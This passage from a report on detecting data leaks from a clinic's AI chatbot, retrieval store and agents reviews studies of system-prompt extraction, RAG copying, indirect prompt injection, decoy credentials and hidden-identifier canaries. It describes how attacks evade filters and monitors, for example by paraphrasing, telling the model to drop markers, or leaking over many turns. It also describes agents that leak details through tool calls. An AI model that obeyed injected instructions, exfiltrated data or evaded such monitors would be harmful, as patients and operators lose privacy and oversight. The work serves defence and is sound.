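The number of attacks is also unclear. Six runs of 500 rounds, with ten attacks per round, make 30,000 attacks, but the paper gives the total as 15,000, which may be the number for each of the two set-ups. Six of the seven authors are at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools. The zero may still be correct, but both points are reasons to want an independent repeat.

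In 2023, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that looked for word sequences shared with the prompt, then designed an attack that got past it. This contradicts another claim by Deep and colleagues, that nobody had previously tested output filtering against an attacker who adapts.

### Measuring what a filter misses

A fairer test scores leaks differently from the way the filter detects them. Das, Amini and Wu (2025) used such a test in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Their filter blocked answers containing the whole system prompt or a long enough piece of it, but they counted an extraction as successful if the answer was very close to the prompt in meaning.

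The tests covered three kinds of attack on five models with three collections of prompts, 45 combinations in all. With the filter on, the success rate was below 8 per cent in 42 of them. In the other three it was 15, 21 and 32 per cent, and all three involved a collection of short role-playing prompts. The attacks were designed to obtain the prompts' exact wording, which a filter of this kind catches best.

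*PSM* (2025) reports that a filter for exact wording was less effective when attackers asked for a translation or paraphrase of the system prompt. The filter blocked any answer that shared five consecutive words with the prompt. In one set of tests with ordinary extraction requests, it cut attack success rates from 27 to 59 per cent down to 3 to 18 per cent. When the requests called for a translation or paraphrase, it cut them only from 17 to 59 per cent down to 11 to 48 per cent.

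*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in extracting "skills", the instruction files that an agent loads for particular tasks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never produced an exact copy of the target file in the tests. Yet in one set-up, its answers scored 99.7 out of 100 for overlap with the file's wording. Small encoding errors in the output prevented an exact match. A marker is much shorter than a whole file, so it is more likely to escape such errors, but one changed character is enough to hide it from an exact search.

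### Looser searches

A monitor can allow for small changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, includes a 28-character canary to show whether a model has seen the test material. Its check first ignores differences in capital letters and spacing. If there is still no exact match, it compares the marker with every stretch of the answer of the same length and calculates

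similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer string)

A similarity of 0.85 or more counts as a match, which allows up to four edits in 28 characters.

This tolerance is safer for a long random string than for a patient number. For a nine-digit number, the same threshold allows one edit. If every number at the clinic starts with 4471, 45 other possible numbers differ from Maren's in one digit, and some may belong to real patients. The clinic should therefore ignore spaces and hyphens in her number but require every digit to match.

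A string search that tolerates typing errors can still miss a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues therefore combine a measure of word overlap with a second language model that judges how much of the protected text an answer reveals. This can catch leaks that a string search misses, but the judging model can make mistakes or be manipulated. Rebuff, for example, uses a model to judge incoming messages, and Gakh and Bahsi found that users could trick that model into scoring an attack as harmless.

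PromptKeeper, one of the defences that Yang and colleagues evaluated, instead uses a statistical test to check whether the probabilities of the words in an answer suggest that the answer came from the system prompt. It generally leaked less than instruction-based defences, but it also wrongly flagged many ordinary answers as leaks. Usefulness scores for its answers to harmless questions fell to between 4.0 and 5.6 out of 10, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for the instruction-based defences.

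An attacker can also spread an extraction over several messages, so that no single answer reveals much. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, which detects such attacks by looking for sequences of related questions within a conversation. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary messages, it detected between 91 and 100 per cent of the attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4 per cent. It could complement a marker, because it may detect an attempt in which the marker never appears. However, it ignores the model's answers, so it can't determine whether the prompt leaked, and it doesn't connect questions sent from separate accounts.

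### A random string or an invented patient?

No published study seems to have compared a random string with an invented person as the marker in a system prompt, so the choice between them has to rest on related evidence and on how each would fit into the prompt.

A model is probably more likely to repeat an invented patient's entry than a bare string placed in front of the instructions. Maren's entry is part of the instructions, as the example of an appointment note, so a model that copies the instructions word for word should copy the entry too.

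A model can also repeat a random string if the prompt gives the string a purpose, as Gakh and Bahsi's added rule did. Deep and colleagues' three secrets also had a purpose, and an attacker got all three from each of three undefended models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But that attacker was looking for credentials, and someone who wants the clinic's prompt has no reason to ask for a marker.

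Unlike a random string, Maren's entry looks like private medical data, so a model trained to protect such data may reveal the rest of the prompt but withhold her details. A privacy filter might also replace her number with asterisks, so the clinic should search for the number before that filter runs.

A random string has no meaning to paraphrase, so a model that paraphrases the prompt will either copy the string or lose it. Much the same is true of Maren's number, but a paraphrase might keep some of her other details, which someone reading the logs could recognise.

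If four details each had an independent 40 per cent chance of surviving a paraphrase, at least one would survive 87 per cent of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a model that summarises the prompt may drop all four at once by reducing the entry to "an example appointment note".

The random string is better for avoiding false alarms because the model has no reason to mention it. It should almost never appear in an innocent answer, although Gakh and Bahsi's rule for repeating it seems to have made such appearances more common. Maren's details could appear whenever a user asks what an appointment note looks like. A weak model might even copy her allergy into a real patient's note. The alarm would then correctly identify text from the system prompt, but there would have been no attack. The clinic would still have found a dangerous error in the patient's note.

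The clinic could combine the two by adding a long random reference code, different for each conversation, to Maren's example note. The model may well copy the code along with the note, and the code would be too long to match a real reference by accident. Nobody seems to have tested this design, but the clinic could do so by sending known extraction requests to its own chatbot and counting how many of the answers that reveal its instructions contain the code.

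## Can decoy records catch someone copying a retrieval store?

Decoy records can catch someone who copies a large part of a retrieval store. If a copier takes 5 per cent of the records at random, 50 decoys give a 92 per cent chance that at least one is among them. Decoys will rarely catch someone who looks up a single real patient, because that search will almost never return a decoy.

The clinic could also have the application add a marker to every passage it fetches, before the passage goes to the model. Maren's record, a decoy in the store, can reach an answer only if a search fetches it, whereas a marker is in the model's context for every answer that uses the store. A marker can therefore reveal the copying of even a single passage, provided the model copies the marker too. The markers are never saved in the store, so someone who steals the database file gets all the decoys but no markers.

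### How much can a copier get?

In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) copied documents from five retrieval systems, each holding 1,000, by getting the model to repeat the retrieved passages. Their method recovered between 68.5 and 96.9 per cent of the documents within 1,000 or 2,000 queries, depending on the system. Recovering half the documents took 208 queries for the easiest store and 997 for the hardest. When the researchers added a safety model that screened both prompts and answers, the method still recovered between 50.7 and 96.3 per cent.

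The five systems used small open models, but a stronger model may leak more. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks under four defences in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, and no defence stopped every attack. When an attack asked for the retrieved text word for word, OpenAI's GPT-4o models repeated it more faithfully than two small open models. Qi and colleagues attributed this to the OpenAI models following instructions better.

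### How many decoys does it take?

Suppose a copier takes each record with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of missing one decoy is 1 − f, and the chance of missing all k decoys is (1 − f)ᵏ. Therefore

P(at least one decoy taken) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 0.05 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92.

| Share of the store copied | 10 decoys | 50 decoys | 200 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
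| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the size of the store. Fifty decoys are as likely to catch a copier who takes 5 per cent of 100,000 records as one who takes 5 per cent of 1,000, although the first copier takes far more patients' data.

Adding decoys also makes the first one likely to turn up sooner. If a copier takes records one at a time in random order from a store with m real records and k decoys, it takes an average of m/(k + 1) real records before the first decoy. With 10,000 real patient records, that average is about 196 for 50 decoys and about 909 for 10.

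Planting decoys in bulk is an old idea. *Mirage* (2010), a paper on protecting shops' stock data, describes how defenders of personal-data systems generated many synthetic records so that an intruder would be more likely to encounter one. *Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) recounts an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who approved loans. The students could earn a larger commission by improperly passing customers to an outside lender. When fake loan requests made up 20 per cent of the list, the researchers detected all the misuse. These fakes promised large commissions, so they probably caught more misuse than the same number of ordinary-looking records would have.

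The formula doesn't apply to an employee who looks up a neighbour. The employee is searching for one real name rather than sampling the store, so a decoy comes back only if it happens to resemble the query.

### Why copying is not random

Most retrieval stores search by similarity. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The application does the same to the question and fetches the nearest few passages. The records a copier gets therefore depend on the questions asked and on where each record lies in that space.

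Searches seldom return some records. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes "hubs", passages that turn up for 20 to 50 per cent of queries or more, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for normal ones, and "anti-hubs", which almost never turn up. *HypRAG* (2026) measured the effect on 100,000 passages with 6,980 queries that each fetched ten. The queries could fetch at most 69,800 different passages, so at least 30 per cent had to go unfetched, and random fetching would have left out about half. The worst search model left out 97.45 per cent. The paper argues against that model's design, so a clinic's search should be less uneven, but a decoy could still be a record that hardly any query returns.

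The formula overstates the chance of detection when searches find decoys less often than real records, or when the decoys tend to come up together. Uneven retrieval alone does not have this effect. If half of the 50 decoys never come up and the others come up twice as often as the average record, the chance of catching a copier who takes 5 per cent of the store is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 per cent, slightly higher than with even retrieval.

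Similar decoys will come up in the same searches. If the clinic gives all 50 invented patients a food allergy, someone who copies the cardiology records may miss every one. If the decoys form five tight groups of ten, and a copier gets either all or none of each group, they detect copying only as well as five independent decoys would. The chance of catching someone who takes 5 per cent of the store falls from 92 to 23 per cent.

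Copiers also tend to move through a store by topic. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Connect the Dots* that a simple copier builds each question from the last answer. Picking out keywords keeps the copier on the same subject, while asking for a continuation can lead away from anything in the store. Their own method maps what it has found and aims each question at a gap, reaching 66.8 per cent of the documents on average within 1,000 queries. This kind of copier takes more but is easier to catch with decoys, because its questions spread across the store. Someone who copies one department's records and stops may never retrieve a decoy.

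Many fetches also return passages the copier already has. In Qi and colleagues' tests, only 12 to 61 per cent of the passages an attack fetched were new, depending on the attack. The clinic should therefore calculate f from the number of different records taken, which may be far smaller than the number of passages fetched.

To make the formula a fair guide, the clinic can spread its decoys over departments, ages and diagnoses in the same proportions as its real patients. It can then run a large set of realistic questions to see whether the search finds decoys as often as real records. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that a text's position in the embedding space predicts how hard it will be to find, so the clinic could check a decoy before adding it to the store.

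### When the answer leaves out the marker

A search can fetch Maren's record without her patient number appearing in the answer. Coşğun and colleagues also tested Yao and colleagues' method, which asks natural questions without telling the model to repeat anything. Its questions retrieved 38 to 84 per cent of the documents in the five stores, but at most 1 per cent of the documents appeared in close to their original wording, because the model answered in its own words.

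Coşğun and colleagues did not test whether short details such as numbers survived in those answers. If Maren's number appears in only half of the answers that draw on her record, f in the formula becomes f × 0.5, and the chance of catching a copier who takes 5 per cent of the store with 50 decoys falls from 92 to 72 per cent. That calculation still assumes that the decoys' chances are independent, but a copier whose questions never call for a patient number could take all 50 decoys, and a search for their numbers would find nothing.

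Some defences make this worse. One of the four that Qi and colleagues tested tells the model to summarise the retrieved passages instead of quoting them. This reduced copying under every attack, but a summary is likely to drop a patient number, so the clinic would lose some of its alarms. The strongest of the four discards passages that don't match the question closely enough, but when the researchers made it strict, it also discarded passages that real users needed.

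Because the clinic runs the store, it can log which passages each search fetches and raise an alarm when one of them is a decoy, even if the number never appears in the model's answer. The owner of stolen records can't do this when they are in a stranger's retrieval store, because the owner sees only the answers.

An innocent question can also fetch a decoy, because the search returns several near matches. The clinic could therefore wait to act until one account has fetched several different decoys. Waiting for three out of 50 would cut the chance of catching someone who takes 5 per cent of the store from 92 to 46 per cent. For someone who takes 20 per cent, the chance would stay above 99 per cent. Someone copying the store could stay below the limit by spreading the questions over many accounts.

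### A marker in every retrieved passage

CanaryRAG, the defence introduced in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, uses random strings as canaries instead of invented people. After the search, the application inserts the strings into the fetched passages, by default at the beginnings of sentences, and then gives the passages to the model. The store itself doesn't change, and detection doesn't depend on the search finding a decoy. The strings aren't needed to answer an ordinary question, so their appearance in an answer suggests that the model is copying the passages.

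As the model writes, CanaryRAG holds back each stretch of the answer until it has searched that stretch and the next one together for markers. If it finds a marker, it stops the answer. Each stretch is at least as long as the longest marker.

A copier who knows about the markers may tell the model to leave them out or disguise its output. To catch this, CanaryRAG runs a second model in parallel, hidden from the user. This model receives the user's message, one of the fetched passages with its markers, and an instruction to reveal the markers. If the message is innocent, the second model should reveal them. An order to hide or alter the markers is likely to affect the second model too, so some will be missing from its output. Missing markers raise an alarm, but most of the tests allowed for one missing marker because language models do not always copy perfectly.

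The researchers tested CanaryRAG on three systems, each with 500 passages of medical conversations, Wikipedia text or biomedical text. They used two published attacks that adapt their questions to earlier answers, allowed up to 1,500 attempts, and started each attack with ten prompts on the right subject. The attacks recovered between 49.6 and 97.4 per cent of the passages without a defence, and between 0.2 and 8.8 per cent with CanaryRAG. On average, CanaryRAG cut recovery to 4 per cent of the undefended level, compared with 67 per cent for summarising the passages and 60 per cent for RAGFort, the best of the other defences tested. The copier could continue after every alarm in these tests, so a clinic that suspended the account would lose even less.

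A separate test on the medical system measured how often CanaryRAG detected an attack.

| Attack | Detected without the parallel run | Detected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Tries to keep the markers out of the answer | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Tries to disguise the answer | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Both adaptive attacks also delayed the request to copy in an attempt to get past the parallel run. The results come from one system, and the researchers designed the attacks themselves, so a determined outsider might find a more effective one.

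The 98.2 per cent is surprising because Gakh and Bahsi found that a random string in front of a system prompt caught almost no extractions. One difference is that CanaryRAG scatters its strings through the text that the copier wants. The attacks also demanded faithful copies of the passages, which makes it harder for the model to skip a string in the middle. Placement made some difference in CanaryRAG's own tests against adaptive attacks, where strings between passages detected 88.4 per cent, those at the ends of sentences 93.0 per cent, and those at the beginnings 94.1 per cent.

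CanaryRAG needs 1.90 times as much computation as an undefended system, but users waited hardly any longer for an answer because the second model runs at the same time as the first. False alarms on ordinary questions were rare.

### What CanaryRAG does not protect

CanaryRAG is designed to stop someone from rebuilding the store. According to the paper, it does not guarantee the privacy of "any individual fact, record, or attribute". If a user asks an ordinary question about one patient and the model answers in its own words, neither check should raise an alarm, because the answer contains no marker and nothing in the question stops the second model from revealing the markers.

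The same is true of someone who copies the whole store through ordinary questions. The recovery figures would not show this copying, because a passage counted as recovered only if the output was close to the original in both wording and meaning. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* argues that paraphrases are little use to a copier, who can't recover the original detail from them or tell which parts the model made up.

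That argument is reasonable for a novel or a technical manual, but much weaker for patient records, because a sentence that gives a patient's diagnosis in new words is still a serious leak. Paraphrases can also be good enough to build a rival service. Yao and colleagues built a substitute from what their natural questions had revealed, and its answers scored up to 0.699 for similarity to the original's.

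### Does the answer depend on the record?

A model can reveal something about a private record without repeating any of it. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured this for examples that an operator puts in the model's context to show it how to do a task. A clinic might include 20 real patient notes, each with its correct label.

The researchers started with 20 private examples and tossed a fair coin to decide whether to replace one of them with a canary. They sent the model a question meant to draw out the canary, then guessed from the output whether the canary was among the examples. They usually repeated this 100 times. Someone who learns nothing from the output will guess right about 50 per cent of the time, while a score of 100 per cent means the output always reveals whether the canary was present.

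The canaries Choi and colleagues tried were random strings of 64 hexadecimal digits, sequences of 16 rare word fragments, and false statements such as one about the sun rising in the west. None was an invented person. The random strings generally worked best. Some questions contained the canary and asked for one label if it was in the context and another if it was not. A tester must already know the canary to ask these questions, so a clinic could use them but a stranger could not.

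The first two defences changed the system prompt, for example by adding fake secrets. The third used another model, GPT-5, to inspect each output and block it if it revealed private information. This stopped a cruder attack that asked for whatever private data the model had. It did not stop the researchers' own questions, which still caused full leakage under all three defences in all three models tested. A single label looks harmless, so the inspecting model is unlikely to block it, but the label can still reveal whether a particular record is in the context.

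Differentially private methods did better. They divide the examples into groups, ask the model the same question once with each group, and add random noise when they combine the answers. A canary can affect only the group it is in. As the researchers raised ε, which weakens the guarantee, they guessed correctly more often. They converted their results into a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ the larger of ln(TPR/FPR) and ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR))

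TPR is the share of runs with the canary that the tester identifies correctly, and FPR is the false positive rate. If these are 90 and 10 per cent, both expressions equal ln 9, so ε is at least about 2.2, before any allowance for sampling error. Even with little or no noise, the private methods did noticeably worse on the task than a model that used the examples directly.

A clinic could adapt this test to its retrieval store by asking the same question many times, with and without Maren's record among the fetched passages, and checking whether the answers differ more than they would by chance. Choi and colleagues chose their canaries and questions to produce the worst leak they could, so a realistic record and an ordinary question would probably reveal less.

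### Asking from another customer's account

A single record is protected mainly by a rule about who may fetch it, and a decoy is a good way to test that rule. Suppose several clinics rent the same application and their records share one store. The tester plants Maren's record under the first clinic's account, logs in as the second clinic, and asks about her. If her record comes back, the separation between the accounts has failed. Coverage is no longer a problem, because the tester knows what to ask for.

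This failure is likely without a safeguard, because a search ranks records by relevance, regardless of permission. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 synthetic documents into one system shared by three tenants (customers or departments with their own data on shared software). They then sent 300 questions from one tenant about another's documents. Adding a permission filter cut the share of questions that fetched another tenant's text from 98 to 100 per cent to zero.

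The filter also withstood 90 questions designed to make the system ignore its rules. It works on the search results before they reach the model, so manipulating the model doesn't affect it. But a dishonest customer can bypass the filter if it runs in the customer's own software, so Arceo and Narsing recommend running it on the server.

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) defines a leakage rate over every ordered pair of tenants, because the first may be able to read the second's data even if the second can't read the first's. A system with 20 clinics as tenants has 380 pairs to test.

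The test also needs searches that ought to succeed. In one of Arceo and Narsing's set-ups, the store searched everyone's records first and removed the forbidden ones afterwards. This found all the relevant permitted passages when the store held 100 passages, but 0.2 per cent of them when it held 50,000, because other tenants' passages had filled nearly all the places in the results. A tester who looked only for leaks would have given this system a perfect score. The first clinic should therefore search for Maren too, and the second clinic's failure to find her counts as a pass only if the first clinic succeeds.

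Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran both kinds of search on MemClaw, a commercial service that stores shared notes for groups of AI agents. They set up four groups of six agents under one customer account. One agent in each group wrote two notes with canaries attached, one for its group and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight notes. Of the 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 returned the note. Of the 28 that should have returned the note, 4 did not.

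In another test in the same study, 80 searches by agents from other groups revealed no leaks, but one clean set of searches is limited evidence that the separation works. The paper reports that the separation between customers' accounts held.

An agent that knew a note's identifier could request the note directly, without searching, and the service checked only whether the note belonged to the same customer. An agent without permission to read other groups' notes fetched one this way. The operator fixed the fault the next day. In a repeat test, agents without permission failed in all 36 attempts, and agents with permission succeeded in all 36.

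## What changes when the model is an agent with files, credentials and tools?

An agent can leak a patient's record without showing any of it in the chat. An agent is a model that acts through tools. It can search files, fill in forms, send emails or run other programs, and any of these actions can send data out. The clinic must therefore check everything the agent sends, as well as its replies, for Maren's details.

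### Leaks that never reach the chat

Suppose the clinic's agent visits a supplier's website to order test kits, and a thief has hidden instructions for it on one of the pages. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows the instructions, it might upload a patient list, put a patient's details into a tool call, or add them to the address of a link. Opening that link sends the details to whoever runs the site. The agent may tell the user only that the kits are on their way, so the leak would not appear in its reply.

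*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured hidden leaks in systems where one agent hands work to another. Its 1,000 tasks covered healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task came with 29 sensitive details. The agents needed about three of them, and any other detail that turned up counted as a leak. The planted details included unique marker strings, fake identifiers in valid formats, and plausible statements about people or companies.

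An unnecessary detail appeared in the final answer, the messages between agents or their shared memory in 68.9 per cent of 4,979 runs. In about three-fifths of those runs, it appeared only in the messages or shared memory. These hidden leaks were most common in healthcare, where they occurred in 62.4 per cent of runs. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current rates may differ.

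Data in a message between two of the clinic's own agents is still inside the clinic, although it may end up in a log that an intruder can read. Once an agent includes data in a call to an outside tool, the data has left the clinic. In a smaller test of 100 tasks per model, agents passed unnecessary details to tools in 62 to 86 per cent of tasks, depending on the model.

Filtering the final answer does not stop leaks through these routes. In one comparison, a filter cut leaks in the final answer from 48 to 1 per cent, while leaks inside the system stayed at 31 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for the internal messages and memory. It cut leaks there from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but the share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly because some tasks required them to share the data.

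Exact matching misses many leaks from agents, as it does in chat output. In a breakdown of 226 leaks, exact matching of marker strings found 8 per cent, matching of recognisable formats such as card numbers found about 10 per cent, and a language model that judged meaning found the rest. Many of the planted details were statements with no marker to match, so the 8 per cent is not a detection rate for markers.

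### Showing the model only decoys

A password is easier to protect than a diagnosis, because an agent can use a password without seeing it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, from June 2026, describes a prototype based on this idea. The real credentials stay in the tool runtime (the program that carries out the model's tool calls), and the model's context contains decoys in the same format. When the agent needs the database, it calls the database tool and the runtime supplies the real password. If a malicious web page gets the agent to reveal a password, the agent can reveal only a decoy, and a search for the decoy's exact text raises an alarm.

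Decoy credentials work only if every real credential stays out of the context. If the model can see both real and decoy credentials, and something in the context shows which one opens a real tool, an attacker can ask for that one and avoid the decoys.

In a test on single messages, searching the output for decoys detected 30 per cent of attacks, with no false positives. The full prototype detected 94 per cent, with a false positive rate of 1.8 per cent. Much of the improvement came from a program that checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that the model is about to use a credential. Without access to these activations, the prototype detected 71 per cent.

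The prototype's monitors read ordinary text, not structured tool-call arguments, which are the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool. An agent could therefore put a decoy into a tool's input field without raising an alarm. The paper calls this a "severe structural blind spot" and recommends checking the arguments before the runtime sends them. El Yagoubi and colleagues' results suggest that this gap is large.

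The design only partly carries over to patient records. The runtime could hold Maren's patient number and give the model a temporary reference instead, as it does with a password. But a model that answers questions about a patient's treatment has to read the diagnosis, and can therefore leak it.

### Adding up a slow leak

An attacker can also collect a secret in small pieces over a conversation, so that no single answer contains the whole marker. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists leakage that builds up over a session among the risks that existing work covers least.

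The June prototype includes a monitor for this, called NIMBUS, which estimates how many bits of the secret each answer reveals. One bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. A trained program, the critic, compares the answer with the true secret context and with 16 false ones, and divides its confidence among the 17. If it gives the true context a share p, the score for that turn is

score = log₂(17p)

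An answer that reveals nothing should leave the critic guessing, with p = 1/17 and a score of 0. If the critic is certain, p is 1 and the score is about 4.09 bits, the highest possible for one turn. NIMBUS adds up the scores, and in the main test its budget was 10 bits. It removes suspicious words from an answer once the total reaches 9 bits, and blocks the answer at 10. Two turns can add at most 8.2 bits, so NIMBUS cannot act before the third turn, and other monitors have to catch a secret revealed in a single answer.

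The test of NIMBUS used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each containing four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a credential. NIMBUS caught 90 per cent of the conversations, at turn 9 on average. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12 per cent, and searching for decoys caught 6 per cent.

NIMBUS missed conversations in which the attack came early and ended before the total reached the threshold. An attacker could also start a new session to reset the total, unless the operator carries the total over between sessions. The paper reports no wrongly blocked answers, but all 50 conversations contained attacks, so the test provides little evidence about long, harmless conversations in which small scores might add up.

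A 10-bit budget may suit a long password, but it is too large for a patient record, where the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has HIV, carries at most one bit. If Maren's number has only five free digits, ten bits would narrow 100,000 possibilities to about 100. The true leak may also be larger than the total, because NIMBUS's score estimates a lower bound.

### Canary documents with hidden identifiers

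If an intruder copies the clinic's files and asks an outside AI service to analyse them, the clinic's own monitors may not detect it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that the service check for canaries before its model reads the text. These canaries are whole documents with a hidden identifier. Unlike some decoys, they don't alert their owner when opened, so detection depends on the service or on a proxy, a program that inspects traffic on its way to the service.

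Raz and colleagues hid identifiers in four ways. They replaced ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, inserted invisible characters, swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, or had a small language model write a document whose word choices encode the identifier. They then changed the text in various ways and tried to recover the identifiers from 100 documents per method.

| Change to the text | Spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Word choice |
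|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reformatting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Routine clean-up by a website or program | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-up aimed at hidden marks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Removal of punctuation and capitals | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Combining the methods helps because they fail under different changes, but only if they don't interfere with one another. Documents marked with invisible characters, look-alike letters and encoded word choices kept a readable identifier in 97 per cent of cases after clean-up aimed at hidden marks. That fell to zero when the spaces were also replaced, because the clean-up deleted the substitute spaces, which ran words together and made the word choices unreadable.

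Paraphrasing defeated every method. Raz and colleagues argue that this is burdensome for an intruder, who would have to rewrite every stolen file with a local model and might lose passwords or other exact details. But an intruder with a capable local model could skip the outside service.

### Why an accidental match is so unlikely

Any text might contain odd spaces or foreign letters, so the service needs a way to distinguish a planted identifier from chance. In one version, the organisation feeds a file's name and a secret key into a cryptographic function and keeps 128 bits of the result. The service looks up each string it extracts in a list of valid identifiers. With 10 million identifiers on the list, the chance that a random string matches one is at most

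10⁷ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

In the other version, the identifier includes a digital signature, which the organisation makes with a private key and the service verifies with the matching public key, so the service needs no list of files. With 1,000 organisations registered, the chance of an accidental match is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. But a signed identifier takes 70 bytes instead of 18, and in a timing test the word-choice method recovered only 82 per cent of the signed identifiers, compared with 99 per cent of the shorter ones.

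The word-choice method needs the check because its decoder extracts a string of bits from any document. It did so in all 200 attempts on unmarked text, and the check rejected every string. Across the four methods, 800 attempts produced no false match. That result shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.4 per cent, so the much smaller figures come from calculation. Those figures cover only accidental matches and do not rule out an employee uploading a canary document for an innocent reason.

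Maren's record may be too short for some of these methods. Hiding 18 bytes in spaces takes 72 spaces, more than a brief patient entry contains, so a referral letter or a long case history would work better. The clinic should also keep hidden characters out of her patient number, because an exact search would miss a number with an invisible character in it.

Raz and colleagues tested the whole system on simulated ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. The ransomware used a language model to choose and analyse files from a collection of 288, two of which were canaries. In one run with each kind of canary, the proxy detected the first upload that contained one and cut off the model before the ransomware had locked any files. The ransomware chose files by name, and the canaries looked sensitive. Ten files chosen at random would have included a canary only about 7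 per cent of the time.

### Will an intruder take the decoy?

A tempting decoy may fail if something real is easier to reach. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had small models try to steal synthetic records from a mock database. In the first test, one page leaked the real access key, and the decoys, including a false key in a backup file, were elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent found the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

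Ghifiardi then put a decoy key where the real one had been. Another model used it in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system cut off its access each time. No records escaped in those sessions, but none escaped in 20 others where Ghifiardi just removed the page, so the decoy's added benefit was identifying the intruder. In a later test, a legitimate agent took the decoy key even though it already had a valid one.

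Decoy credentials can also fail because of the software that runs the intruder's agent. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that mask credentials in a tool's output before the model reads them. The agent may then try to log in with the masked version, which a monitor looking for the exact decoy would miss. In 92 per cent of runs, Pasquini and colleagues identified which of four programs was running the agent, using the masked credentials together with other signs such as how long the software waits for a reply.

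### Can an intruder recognise it?

Weinberg's PHANTOM, from May 2026, fits decoy credentials to an organisation to make them harder to recognise. The defender supplies a profile with the organisation's web domain, services, database names and cloud region, and the program draws the names in each decoy from that profile. For example, a decoy key for a payments company has an account name built from the company's name and one of its services.

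The evidence that PHANTOM's decoys fool anyone is weak. The "human acceptance" rates, 100 per cent for PHANTOM's decoys and 6.2 per cent for template-made ones, come from a formula rather than from people. Three simulated scanners gave PHANTOM's decoys an average detection probability of 13 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the template-made decoys. One scanner looked for the organisation-specific terms that PHANTOM inserts, and another looked for the generic terms it avoids.

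Tests on decoy computers provide better evidence, because real models had to judge the decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) had three open models attack a small network containing open-source honeypots. Without help, the models correctly identified 19 per cent of the honeypots. When the prompt included specific clues to known honeypots and a rule for applying them, they identified 97 per cent. The telltale signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, but without the clues the models usually did not recognise them as signs of a decoy.

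The 97 per cent figure applies to well-known honeypots with published weaknesses. The models wrongly flagged a real service 0.7 per cent of the time, but the only real service tested was a login server. The network contained no real industrial devices, so a model that called every industrial device a honeypot would have scored perfectly on those devices.

Even without clues, the models sometimes noticed something odd, such as a login that accepted any password or a web page with an impossible date. *Honeyval* (2026) reports that agents recognised decoy web servers far more often when the responses followed fixed rules than when a language model wrote them.

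A thief could identify Maren's record as a decoy if its details contradict one another. If she was born in 1971, she cannot have had a vaccination in 1968, and a patient who joined the clinic last year should not have a number from a series it stopped using ten years ago. The thief could use a language model to check thousands of records for such conflicts, especially with knowledge of how the clinic makes its decoys. To avoid contradictions, the clinic could take every field in Maren's record from a single life history, much as PHANTOM uses one profile. It could then test whether a model can pick out decoys mixed with real records, first without clues and then with them. Real records contain mistakes too, so a thief who discards every inconsistent record will also discard some real ones.

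The honeypot figures give a rough idea of how much recognition could weaken decoys, although nobody seems to have measured this for invented patients. If a thief takes 5 per cent of a store with 50 independent decoys, the chance of keeping at least one decoy is 92 per cent. That falls to 87 per cent if the thief can recognise and discard 19 per cent of the decoys, and to 7 per cent if the thief can discard 97 per cent. Decoys made from one template could do even worse, because a flaw that exposes one probably exposes them all.

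If the thief's agent discards a decoy, the decoy won't turn up later in a file for sale, but the agent has to read a record before it can judge whether the record is a decoy. If the clinic raises an alarm whenever a search fetches a decoy, the alarm will have gone off before the agent discards it.

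## How often will a decoy record raise a false alarm?

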